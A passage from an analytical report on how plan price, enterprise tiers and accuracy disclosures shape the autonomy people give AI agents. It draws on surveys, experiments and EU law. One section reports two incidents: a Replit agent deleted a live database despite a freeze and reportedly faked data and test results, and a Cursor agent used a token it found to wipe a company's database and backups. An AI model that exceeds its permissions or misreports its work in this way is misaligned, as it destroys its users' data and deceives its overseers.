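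Real subscribers may adjust their trust even more slowly than the participants, who saw the correct answer every time. A subscriber who has stopped checking an agent's work may never learn that it failed.

People also carry their beliefs about an AI from one task to another. When participants finished one subject with an estimate 10 points higher, they began the next about 3 points higher, although the AI's accuracy on the first did not predict its accuracy on the second. A subscriber impressed by how well an agent writes code could therefore expect too much of it when it books travel. This is consistent with the students' caution about email, because people can think an agent is competent and still want final approval before it contacts someone.

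### Why a difference between plans would prove little

If a vendor reported that customers on its $200 plan turned off approval more often than customers on its $20 plan, experience alone could explain the difference. Anthropic's rates are 20% for new users and 40% for experienced ones. If price had no effect on these rates, and 30% of customers on the $20 plan were experienced, compared with 80% on the $200 plan, the plans' overall rates would be 26% and 36% respectively.

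Heavy users have an obvious reason to buy the larger plan because they run into the limits of the smaller one. Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a separate Anthropic analysis. The vendor could compare customers on the two plans who have the same number of sessions, but they would probably still be doing different work. Among developers who build their own agents on Claude, Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic recommends its more expensive plans for longer and more complex tasks, so it should expect users on those plans to approve fewer actions step by step.

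Comparing free with paid users is even harder. Claude Code isn't part of Anthropic's free plan, so free users have no permission settings to compare. Where both groups have an agent, the paid one may run on a better model, which could justify giving it more autonomy.

Zou's survey of AI users recorded their plan and their trust but did not report trust by plan. Selection would have complicated that comparison too, since people who choose different plans may already differ in how much they trust AI.

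Researchers have begun running experiments on AI pricing. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) offered some participants a free plan and a $20 subscription, and offered others a third, ad-supported option as well. The free plan came with an older model and the subscription with the latest one, so the experiment could not separate the effect of price from that of quality. No study appears to have directly tested the effect of an agent's tier yet.

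### An experiment that could isolate price

Researchers could extend the two-group test from the first section to enterprise plans and also vary who pays, because a plan's label and the payment could affect trust for different reasons. Four randomly assigned groups, all using the same agent with a known error rate, would be enough.

| What participants hear about the agent | Who pays |
|---|---|
| It comes from a free plan | Nobody |
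| It comes from a $200-a-month plan | The researchers |
| It comes from a $200-a-month plan | The participant, through a small fee taken from money earned earlier in the study |
| It comes from an enterprise plan | The researchers, acting as the employer |

Comparing the free group with people whose $200 plan the researchers paid for would show how a high price affects people who spent nothing. Charging some participants a fee for the same plan would test whether the paid-advice effect extends to agents. The enterprise group would show whether the word "enterprise", together with an employer's apparent approval, has a larger effect than a high price.

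All participants would start with the same permission settings and do the same office tasks. The researchers would plan for the agent to make errors on some tasks, such as sending a file to the wrong client. Before each task, participants would choose whether to approve every step, approve only risky ones or let the agent work alone. The researchers would record those choices, the errors that got through and each participant's estimate of the agent's success rate. Including both reversible and irreversible tasks would show whether a premium label affects the actions people are most cautious about.

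Participants should also have something to lose, so the experiment should deduct the costs in the earlier example from their budgets. They would then do best to check an agent that succeeds 85% of the time, but not one that succeeds 95% of the time. Testing both agents would show whether a high price leads people to trust the weaker agent too much or to waste less time checking the better one.

The study would have to be large. Suppose 40% of people let the free agent run without approval and the researchers want to detect a rise to 50%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number needed in each group is roughly

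(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384.

A slightly more exact formula gives about 390 people per group, or 1,560 across all four groups. With 100 people per group, the researchers could reliably detect a rise from 40% to 60% but would probably miss anything much smaller. Detecting a rise from 40% to 45% would take about 1,530 people per group.

A vendor could recruit enough people for a pricing study from its own customers. It could offer the same plan at randomly chosen discounts, then compare the permission settings of people who paid different amounts. The comparison would need to include everyone who received an offer, whether or not they subscribed, because a higher price would deter some of the people who trusted the agent least.

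## Do companies give enterprise agents more autonomy than their reliability warrants?

Surveys from 2026 show that some companies let AI agents act without review while admitting that their controls are weak, but many others hardly let agents act at all. None of the surveys appears to compare customers on different tiers or measure how reliable the agents are, so they offer only indirect evidence on whether companies trust enterprise products too much.

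### Who buys the agent and who sees its mistakes

An individual subscriber pays for an agent, chooses its settings and sees its mistakes. In a large company, different people usually do these things. Executives or a purchasing team choose the vendor, an IT or security team decides what the agent can access, and other employees use it and see its mistakes.

Employees can hide an agent's errors from their managers just by fixing them. In the earlier example, an agent gets 850 of 1,000 tasks right, each check costs $5, and each uncaught failure costs $50. Suppose staff check every task and correct 135 of the 150 failures without reporting them. A manager who hears only about the other 15 could conclude that the agent is 98.5% reliable and that the checks waste money. The company is spending $5,750 on checks and uncaught failures, and the manager would expect to spend only $750 without the checks.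 But all 150 failures would then get through, at a cost of $7,500.

Monitoring software often can't correct the manager's mistake. *The agent evaluation gap*, a June 2026 survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, covered 157 organisations with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 51% monitored only whether their live agents were functioning, for example whether they responded quickly and without technical errors. That kind of monitoring would not detect an agent that promptly returned the wrong revenue figure. Just 23% automatically checked whether the answers were right.

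Successes can also be shared more widely than failures. *AI enthusiasts are in a race against time* (Majors, 2026) describes a conference talk about software projects that AI had supposedly finished in weeks instead of a year. Some listeners were eager to show the recording to engineers who resisted shipping code without reading it. But the speaker's colleagues told Majors that the projects had been "a horror show" and that some teams were still cleaning up months later. This is one second-hand story, but the listeners would not have heard the colleagues' account in the talk.

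Surveys also show that leaders are more positive than technical staff. Riverbed (2025) questioned 1,200 business leaders and technical specialists about using AI to run IT systems. Among leaders, 53% said AI had exceeded its original goals, compared with 42% of specialists. Kobie (2026), in *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations*, describes people with technical skills as the most pessimistic in Riverbed's 2026 survey too.

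The specialists aren't necessarily right. Leaders may have been judging the financial return while specialists judged the technical work, and people who repair a system see more of its failures than its successes. But leaders who approved the purchase have a reason to call it a success, and Olivola's experiments suggest that money already spent can also influence colleagues who didn't spend it.

Executives may not know how much autonomy their agents have. The security company Darktrace found that 18% of executives said AI could act independently in their security operations, compared with 14% of security professionals overall. The gap is small, but it suggests that surveys of executives may overstate how much agents do on their own.

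Buyers have many concerns besides reliability. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports what 107 companies considered most important when choosing software to coordinate their agents. Flexibility came first (29%), followed by security and permissions (17%), then production reliability and control over the agents (15% each). Jitterbit's *The State of Agentic AI & Automation* found that 47% of businesses ranked factors such as security and auditability as a top consideration. A security certificate could satisfy those concerns without any evidence that the agent is reliable.

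Plumb's figures show little sign that high spending impressed the buyers. Only 4% gave total cost as their main consideration, and respondents rated their software's value for money at 3.63 out of 5, well below their overall satisfaction of 4.17. The buyers also cared about reliability. 30% said their main goal was reliable completion of tasks, the most common answer. Only 7% chose the experience of the people using the software, who are often the first to notice errors.

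### What companies say they allow

VentureBeat has repeatedly asked companies whether they would let an agent change "production", the live systems that customers depend on, if the change had passed automated tests but no person had reviewed it. Companies could answer that they already allowed this for low-risk agents, were working toward it within 12 months, or ruled it out for the foreseeable future. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that, among companies that use autonomous agents, the share giving either of the first two answers fell from 75% in July to 56% in August.

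The 56% includes many companies that still review every change. In August, 32% of companies with autonomous agents already allowed unreviewed changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were working toward it. Among all 140 respondents, including companies with no autonomous agents, about 38 (27%) already allowed unreviewed changes.

Companies may have become more cautious over the summer, but the evidence is weak. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%, too large a change to be chance if the samples were random. More of August's respondents had the final say on AI purchases, but the fall also appeared among those buyers alone, from 88% to 61%. But July's survey had only 108 respondents, according to Renascence, so the 88% is based on fewer than 50 people.

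VentureBeat also used a different group of volunteers each month, drawn from its readers and panel members. In the same month that support for unreviewed changes fell, use of OpenAI's own testing tools rose from 31% to 59%. Large organisations seldom adopt software that quickly, so the two months' groups probably differed in other ways, which could also explain some of that fall in support.

The earlier rise, from 66% in June to 75% in July, may not be real either. VentureBeat's June figure seems to be a share of all companies surveyed, including those that had no autonomous agents. Another 22% ruled out unreviewed changes. If the remaining 12% had no autonomous agents, leaving them out, as the July figure does, would make June's figure 75% too.

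Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports a much larger survey that found more autonomy. It covered 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For each of five types of AI, between 54% and 59% said their teams' systems could either act within defined rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval. In the same survey, 87% said their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI.

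The question combined systems that nobody routinely reviews with systems that need no approval, and it covered predictive analytics and robotic process automation as well as chatbots and virtual agents. Companies have used robotic process automation for years to copy data between forms by following fixed rules. A manager could let such software run alone without trusting an AI agent to do anything.

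PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that every wholesale company in its survey, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction companies limited agents to looking up information. None fully allowed an agent to act autonomously. The wholesalers still used AI for 35 of the 75 tasks in the survey.

PYMNTS surveyed only 60 technology executives, all at American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. The percentages are consistent with three groups of 20. If those were the group sizes, the 5% of retailers that let agents act with human approval would be one company. PYMNTS describes the look-up limit sometimes as what companies do and sometimes as what they would do, so some executives may have been describing a policy for agents they didn't yet have.

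### Why the answers differ so much

Millares (2026), in *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds*, reports that 98% of enterprise leaders would let agents change production systems on their own, "provided the right safeguards are in place". The condition makes it easy for even a sceptic to agree, because it leaves open whether the right safeguards exist.

Cisco (2026), which sells networking equipment, reports that 24% of its survey respondents endorsed full autonomy with no human oversight. But it also reports that all 1,396 respondents wanted conditions such as approval gates and ways to override the AI. At least some respondents must therefore have endorsed both no oversight and some form of it, so the 24% should not be taken literally.

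| Reported by | Who answered | What they were asked about | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millares | Enterprise leaders | Letting agents change live systems, given the right safeguards | 98% would |
| Cisco | 1,396 IT leaders | High or full autonomy on live networks | 80% in favour |
| Pogorelec | 3,600 business decision-makers | Several types of AI acting without routine review or without approval | 54% to 59% say theirs can |
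| Plumb | 140 VentureBeat readers and panel members | Changing live systems after automated tests alone, now or within a year | 56% of those with autonomous agents |
| Kobie | IT managers and technology leaders | AI making operational decisions without human approval | 77% say their organisation doesn't want it |
| Darktrace | Security professionals | AI acting independently in security operations today | 14% say theirs can |
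| PYMNTS | 60 technology executives | Fully autonomous action by agents | No company allows it |

Companies tend to accept more agent autonomy in principle than they allow now, and they expect to allow more in future. According to Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% of leaders expect most agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. In Riverbed's 2026 survey, 90% wanted agents to run IT operations autonomously within two years, but only about a fifth of organisations had automated operations at the time.

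A company can also be cautious with some agents and permissive with others. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, found that people verified 69% of agents' decisions and that 64% of organisations used both supervised and autonomous agents. An executive at one of those organisations could truthfully report in one survey that its agents act alone and in another that people approve their actions.

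Many of the companies behind these surveys benefit from particular answers. Riverbed's *What Leaders and Technical Specialists Say About AI* (2025) includes a pitch for software that "helps teams fix issues before users even notice" alongside its findings. A company that sells monitoring or security tools gains when customers want agents but worry about controlling them. Cisco has more to gain from enthusiasm about automated networks. These interests can influence which questions the companies ask and which answers they put in the headline, though they don't make the figures false.

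The sponsor of the survey of 3,600 decision-makers is less clear, but it may be Avanade, a technology consultancy that sells help with adopting AI. Pogorelec names Vanson Bourne, the research firm that ran the survey, and quotes Avanade's chief executive. Avanade's *Mid-market organizations bullish about AI, expecting up to 4X returns* shows that the company commissioned Vanson Bourne for a survey in 2024.

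### Caution and overconfidence

*Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 developers and technology professionals by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers. Most organisations still limited their agents' autonomy, and 82% of respondents worried about agents' accuracy and security. This widespread caution makes it hard to argue that companies simply trust whatever they have paid for.

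Higher spending on AI has not made companies less hesitant about it. *Companies Are Investing in AI, Despite Trusting It Less* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents to Riverbed's 2026 survey had increased their AI spending, while hesitation about AI rose by 4 percentage points. The companies that spent more may not be the ones that became more hesitant, but if spending on AI generally increased trust in it, hesitation should have fallen as budgets grew.

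Cautious companies aren't necessarily well calibrated, though. A wholesaler that only lets its agents look things up may be right that they're unreliable, or it may be paying staff to do work the agents could do safely.

The best evidence of excessive autonomy comes from companies that are dissatisfied with their own controls. Of the 3,600 decision-makers surveyed, 54% said some of their AI could act without routine review or approval, and 87% said their controls needed improvement. If all of them answered both questions, at least 41% must have said both. Among companies that had deployed AI quickly, 25% reported losing visibility or control of it, or losing track of agents' permissions.

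Some of these respondents may have wanted less control, however. Since 87% also said AI projects needed faster authorisation, a manager who agreed that the approval process needed to be "better" may have meant that it was too slow. Almost any company will also agree that its controls could improve. It is more worrying that 45% believed their people used AI output without checking its accuracy or suitability, although they were reporting a belief rather than a measurement.

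Many companies also know that their tests miss failures. In VentureBeat's August survey, 61% of companies that test agents before release said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed those tests and then failed customers in the previous 12 months. June's figure was 50%, or 54% excluding companies that ran no tests. These figures don't measure reliability, because a company with one failure in ten thousand tasks counts the same as a company with one in ten.

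Such failures haven't made all companies cautious. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that the share of organisations that fully trusted automated tests nearly tripled from 5% between June and July, while the share reporting failures stayed about the same. Most of the increase came from companies that had not yet had a failure, but those that had were the most likely to be removing human review.

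VentureBeat treats this as a sign of overconfidence, but it could also reflect how much each company uses agents. A company with a hundred agents has more chances to see one fail than a company with two, and more to gain from automating their review. It could therefore be more likely both to have had a failure and to automate review, even if it has learned from its failures.

Removing human review can be sensible when failures cost little. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes to a company's software, of which 100 are faulty, and automated tests catch 80 of the faulty ones. If all the good changes pass, 920 changes remain, of which 20 are faulty. A human review that costs $50 per change and catches every fault would cost $46,000, so it is worthwhile only if a failure costs more than $2,300. Failures in many low-risk changes would cost less than that.

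The company may overestimate its tests. If it thinks they catch 95 of the 100 faulty changes, it will expect only 5 to get through and will skip review whenever a failure costs less than $9,050. It will then miss some reviews that would have saved money. In June, 29% of companies complained that automated test results didn't match what happened in real use, the most common complaint about such tests. A company with this problem could give an agent too much autonomy even if the agent's price didn't influence it.

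Comparing companies by size doesn't show a tier effect either. Large organisations are presumably more likely to buy enterprise plans. In June, 70% of those with at least 2,500 employees allowed unreviewed changes or were working toward them, compared with 64% of smaller ones. But the groups had only 57 and 100 members, so the margin of error on the 6-point difference is about 15 points. Larger companies may also have better engineers and more thorough tests, which would justify more autonomy.

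### Two deleted databases

Two well-documented incidents show how an agent can get more power than its customer meant to give it. In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a company whose tools let people build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to live systems.

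Lemkin's company, SaaStr, reported that it had told the agent many times not to make changes, including eleven times in capital letters. But the agent still had direct access to the live data, and nothing prevented it from ignoring the warnings. Replit used a single database for development and the live product, which SaaStr had never imagined. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent also reportedly produced fake data and test results and wrongly claimed that the deletion could not be reversed. Replit addressed many of the problems in a new release a few days later.

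The second incident happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies to manage bookings and vehicles. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that a coding agent from Cursor was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the resulting outage at 30 hours.

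Accounts differ on who gave the agent that power. The Freedom of the Press Foundation writes that the developer gave the model access to the live system. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, the agent had a problem with its login details and used an access token (a kind of password for software) that it had found. PocketOS had not realised that the token allowed deletions at Railway, the company that hosted its data. The Verge warns that some details come from the chatbot's own explanation, which may be wrong. It also reports that the data was eventually recovered.

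These accounts are compatible if "access" means what the agent could reach, not what anyone intended it to reach. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and left it where the agent could find it. Railway let the same token delete a database without confirmation. PocketOS therefore made the deletion possible, but apparently without deciding to trust the agent with that ability.

Lemkin was using the Replit agent himself, and PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, calls his company a small business, so neither case fits the pattern in which managers don't hear about errors from their staff. Lemkin and Crane lacked information about their suppliers' systems, which an agent's success rate would not have given them. Both cases also became well known because the damage was dramatic, so they can't show how often such failures happen.

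There is no evidence that price influenced either company's permissions. Crane emphasises that the agent ran on Anthropic's "flagship" model, which may mean he expected better from it. But PocketOS didn't know what its token could do, so the company would have been just as exposed if a cheaper agent had found the token.

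## Which disclosures change what people do with AI, and not only what they think of it?

In experiments, telling people how often an AI system is right can change which system they use and whether they follow its advice. General warnings and trust labels have mostly changed people's opinions. None of these experiments measured how people set an agent's permissions, but they suggest that vendors should tell customers how often an agent is right when customers are deciding how much autonomy to give it.

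### How bad products pass for good ones

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof showed how a market can fail when buyers can't see quality. Suppose a good agent is worth $100 a month to a customer and costs its vendor $60 to run, while a bad one is worth $20 and costs $10. If half the agents on sale are good and nobody can tell them apart, buyers will pay up to the average value of $60, and vendors of good agents only break even. If the share of good agents falls to 40%, buyers will pay no more than $52. Vendors of good agents then lose money and leave the market, leaving only the bad products, which Akerlof called lemons.

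"The Market for 'Lemons'" describes a market where buyers can't tell good products from bad ones before they buy, so both sell for the same price and price is no guide to quality. The market for AI agents is less opaque because independent testers publish scores, but someone who reads only the pages describing each plan is in nearly the same position as those buyers.

In theory, good vendors can solve the problem by publishing their success rates. Buyers would then suspect any vendor that stayed silent, so all but the worst would have to publish too. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) notes that this often works only in part, because sellers can publish favourable results and hide the rest, or make the information hard to understand.

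### Choosing among ten AI systems

Erlei and colleagues recruited 330 people online to use a small market in which some AI systems were of low quality, but this was hidden from users. Participants made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. Each time, they could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned them 30 coins, worth about ten cents, whether they or the AI gave it.

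Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, which were right 15% of the time. The good systems were right 90% of the time. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw each system's accuracy in testing, which was either about 90% or about 65%. Every good system had the higher figure, but so did a third of the bad ones, because a system trained on poor data can do well in tests and badly in use. A final group of 30 people, who were shown nine bad systems, also saw a data quality rating that identified all nine.

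The table shows how often an AI's answer would be right if participants made the best use of what they could see. The figures follow from the design of the experiment.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Names only | Test accuracy shown | Accuracy and data quality shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | Not tested |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | Not tested |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 90% |

Delegating therefore made sense for a typical participant when there were three lemons. With six, it made sense only for those who could see test accuracy, and with nine, only for those who could see everything.

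Showing people test accuracy had no detectable effect on how often they delegated decisions to AI. With or without it, they delegated about 60% of decisions when the market had three low-quality AI systems ("lemons"), 48% when it had six and 33% when it had nine. But seeing test accuracy helped them choose better systems, cutting the odds of picking a lemon by about 90% in the market with three lemons and by 55% to 60% in the other two.

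With three lemons, participants who saw test accuracy earned 36 more coins per ten decisions, or roughly one extra correct answer. They earned 24 more with six lemons and 8 more with nine, though the gain with nine may have been chance.

Experience was a poor substitute for this information. Participants learned after each decision whether it was correct, but their estimates of the number of lemons did not improve significantly over the 30 rounds. Feedback also did not stop people from overpaying in Hanaki and colleagues' stock-forecasting experiment.

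Even participants with complete information, who could identify the good system with certainty, delegated only 58% of their decisions. Each earned about 147 coins less than the best possible result, equivalent to five correct answers out of 30. They may have overrated their own judgement or preferred to stay in control. They still earned more than people who saw only names, by the equivalent of about three correct answers in every ten decisions.

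All the systems cost the same, so the experiment can't show whether a high price would still sway people who could see an accuracy figure. Participants also had no way to check an AI's answer before accepting it. A published success rate would probably help customers choose a better agent, but this experiment gives less reason to expect them to delegate the right amount to it.

### Learning that an adviser is poor

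*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, by Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), found that disclosing a single AI adviser's accuracy changed how much people relied on it. The 545 participants read transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. After guessing who was telling the truth in five transcripts, participants saw the AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right about one, two or three of the five. Half the participants learned its score before deciding whether to switch.

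| AI's accuracy | Switched to the AI's guess, score hidden | Switched, score shown | Change from people's own accuracy, score hidden | Change, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | About +10 points | About +10 points |

People who didn't know the AI's accuracy expected it to be right about 60% of the time, whichever version they had. This was correct for the best version, so learning its accuracy made little difference. Without that information, people with the worst version followed its advice about as often as people with the best version did, and became less accurate than they had been alone. Those who learned the worst version's accuracy switched to its answers less often and avoided this loss.

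The evidence that disclosure changed behaviour is stronger than the evidence that it improved results. With the worst AI, the two groups finished with almost the same accuracy, 26% without the score and 25% with it. The group that saw the score did better only when compared with its own first guesses, which happened to be worse than the other group's.

Some people also relied on the AI despite the disclosure. An AI that is right 20% of the time does worse than a random choice among three contestants, so participants who knew its accuracy had little reason to switch to its answer. They still switched for 14% of the transcripts.

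The disclosure was also unusually precise, because it described the AI's performance on the same five transcripts participants were judging. A vendor can only report how an agent did on earlier tasks, which may be easier or harder than the customer's.

The results suggest that a success rate matters most when it differs from what people expect. If a price of $200 a month leads customers to expect 95% reliability, a published rate of 85% should make them more careful. Customers who had expected 70% might become less careful after seeing the same figure.

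### Warnings and trust labels

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested general warnings on 2,610 people. Participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. One group saw no warning, while the others saw a banner throughout the conversation. The mildest banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." A stronger one warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The strongest added that this behaviour had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

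The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The two stronger ones lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust. Even the largest effect was small, with roughly 57% of people who saw no banner trusting the chatbot more than the average person who saw the stronger banner. Neither of the stronger banners reliably changed whether people thought they had been in the right or intended to make amends.

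Despite the study's title, the warnings could have had a small influence on people's judgement. The stronger warnings reduced participants' belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than the 0.11 by which trust in the chatbot's performance fell. The margin of error includes both no effect and a reduction of about 0.2, which is above the 0.15 threshold the researchers had set in advance for an effect that would matter.

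Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the warnings may have failed because people still felt understood by the chatbot or assumed that the problem affected other users. Anthropic's advice that Claude "can sometimes make mistakes" could fail for the simpler reason that it doesn't specify how many mistakes to expect or where.

Labels that grade a product can change opinions more. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants, most of them with a traffic-light label for trustworthiness. People trusted products with a green light more than those with a red one and were more inclined to use them. They also said they would pay more for better-rated products. They rated products without a label about the same as those with a yellow light.

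The result for unlabelled products helps explain why vendors of bad products can stay silent about their quality. If customers assume that an unlabelled product is average, a vendor with a bad one gains by leaving it unlabelled. Pfeuffer concludes that the labels should be compulsory.

The choice between two favourable words seems to matter less. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) described driver-assistance AI as "trustworthy" to about half of 478 people and as "reliable" to the rest. The two groups blamed the AI about equally when things went wrong and were about equally confident driving with it. People who read "trustworthy" expected the AI to be easier to use and thought it more benevolent, but the study tested 13 outcomes, so these two differences could be chance. Everyone saw one of the two words, so the study can't show whether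 either word has an effect compared with no label.

### Why a number might work better than a warning

People can act on a specific error rate because they can compare it with another system's rate, their own ability, or the effort of checking the output. A general warning doesn't allow these comparisons.

However, other differences between the experiments could explain why accuracy figures had larger effects on behaviour. In the experiments with accuracy figures, the questions had correct answers and participants earned money for finding them. People in the warning experiment were judging their own conduct and had no other chatbot to use. Pfeuffer measured only opinions and intentions, so the traffic lights might have changed behaviour if participants had been able to use the products.

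None of these studies gave some people an error rate and others a general warning about the same system, so it is plausible but unproven that a specific number works better. Researchers could test this by telling one group that an agent can make mistakes and another that it gets 15 in 100 expense reports wrong, then counting how many reports each group approves without opening them.

### When a good rating misleads

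Ratings can create the overconfidence they are meant to prevent. Pfeuffer assigned traffic-light labels at random, and a green light raised trust even though the product was no better. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly responded more strongly to the labels, which suggests that knowing about AI may not protect someone from a misleading label.

An accurate figure can also mislead if it measures the wrong thing. In the market with nine lemons, four systems had a test accuracy of about 90%, but only one of them was good, and on average the four were right 34% of the time. Participants who saw the accuracy figures delegated about as much as those who saw only names, so the figures don't seem to have made people more trusting overall. Most of the participants who saw them would have done better by answering for themselves.

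Vendors could create a similar gap by testing agents on unusually easy tasks. Erlei and colleagues cite research finding that public report cards in American health care influenced patients' choices but also gave providers a reason to avoid riskier patients. Customers might widen the gap by assuming that an agent with a good coding score will also book travel well, since people tend to carry their opinion of an AI from one task to another.

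### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most relevant disclosure duties, but most of those in force don't concern reliability. Under Article 50, vendors must design AI systems that interact directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) state that the duty has applied since 2 August 2026 and explicitly include AI agents.

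Lexgo's *The AI Act's Transparency Obligations* (2026) lists the article's other subjects as AI-generated content, emotion recognition and deepfakes. Breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. But a vendor can comply with these rules without publishing a success rate. The basic notice is much like the mildest banner in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, and that banner had no detectable effect. The notice may still stop people from mistaking a machine for a person, but it won't help a subscriber decide whether to check an agent's work.

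Some business customers will eventually receive more information. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what vendors of "high-risk" systems must include in their instructions to the organisations that use them. The instructions must state the expected level of accuracy, how the vendor measured it and any known circumstances that could affect it. They must also explain how people should oversee the system.

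The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan among high-risk uses. An agent that tidies folders or drafts marketing reports would normally fall outside this category, even on an expensive enterprise plan. Article 13 doesn't give private subscribers a right to the accuracy figures, however much they pay.

Even these duties have not started, because the EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, only one had appeared, on how AI vendors manage quality.

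In the United States, the FTC's cases over false claims give vendors a reason not to exaggerate a success rate, but don't require them to publish one. Vendors of most subscription agents are largely free to choose whether to do so.

### What a plan page should state

A vendor could help customers set autonomy sensibly by publishing a table like this one, which uses invented figures for an agent that prepares expense reports.

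| | Free | $20 a month | $200 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Small | Large, then small after the usage limit | Large |
| Reports completed correctly | 70% | 85% with the large model | 85% |
| Agent stopped and asked for help | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong reports presented as finished | 20% | 12% | 12% |
| What the higher price adds | | A stronger model | Ten times the usage, but no better accuracy |

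The page needs to name the model because a plan's model can change while its price stays the same. A $20 subscriber who reached the usage limit would then know to expect the results in the free column. The vendor should also give the test date and effort setting, and repeat the tests whenever it replaces the model.

Disclosing the rates of the two kinds of failure separately would help users decide when to check. In the first section's example, a check costs $5 and a missed failure costs $50. When the agent stops and asks for help, the user already knows that something is wrong, so only wrong reports that look finished can go unnoticed. If these make up 12% of reports, they cost an average of $6 per unchecked report, and the user should keep checking. If the vendor reduced them to 8%, the average would fall to $4 and checking would cost more than it saved, even if the agent still completed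 only 85% of reports correctly.

Customers also need to know what a higher price does not improve. If a pricing page showed the same success rate for the large model on the $20 and $200 plans, customers could see that paying more is no reason to supervise it less. Heavy users would still have a good reason to upgrade. An enterprise page could similarly state that audit logs and single sign-on don't make the agent's reports more accurate.

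The number of tests also matters. An agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 tests scores 90%, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere in the range 79–96%. With 900 successes in 1,000 tests, the range narrows to 88–92%. Vendors would also need to use the same tasks, or let an outside tester choose them, so that no vendor could raise its score by picking easy ones. Erlei and colleagues recommend standard formats for much the same reason.

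Results for a dozen common jobs would be more useful than a promise of "polished work", provided that vendors told customers on the same page not to apply them to other tasks. Vendors could fairly object that no page could cover the thousands of different jobs customers use a general-purpose agent for, but a longer list might be harder to use.

Many office workers never see the plan page because their employer chose the product. Erlei and colleagues recommend putting quality information beside the decision it should inform. For an agent, the screen where a user turns off approval could include a note that 12 in 100 finished reports were wrong in testing. Repeating the note at every permission prompt would probably work less well, since users already approve nearly all of those prompts.

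## What should a buyer test before letting an agent act unreviewed?

Even an accurately reported success rate describes an agent's work on someone else's tasks. Before a company stops reviewing an agent's actions, it should run the agent repeatedly on the company's own tasks and count the failures it could not tolerate separately from the rest.

### What a single score leaves out

An average can hide large differences between kinds of work. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score, 66.5%, but it succeeded in 81% of attempts at retail tasks and only 50% of attempts at travel bookings. OpenAI's older GPT-5.4 succeeded in 68% of booking attempts, so a travel company that chose by overall score would have picked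 the worse agent for its work.

Scores also tend to describe a single attempt. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report only single-attempt scores, too often from one run of the test. But the same agent can succeed at a request today and fail at it tomorrow, because language models choose their words partly at random. Even with that randomness turned off, small variations in how the vendor's computers process a request can change the result.

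Most scores count every failure equally, whether the agent misformatted a date or refunded the wrong customer. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic. Two agents with the same score can therefore expose a company to very different losses.

### Succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer service agents, introduced a stricter measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeds on *c* of *n* attempts, the estimate for that task is

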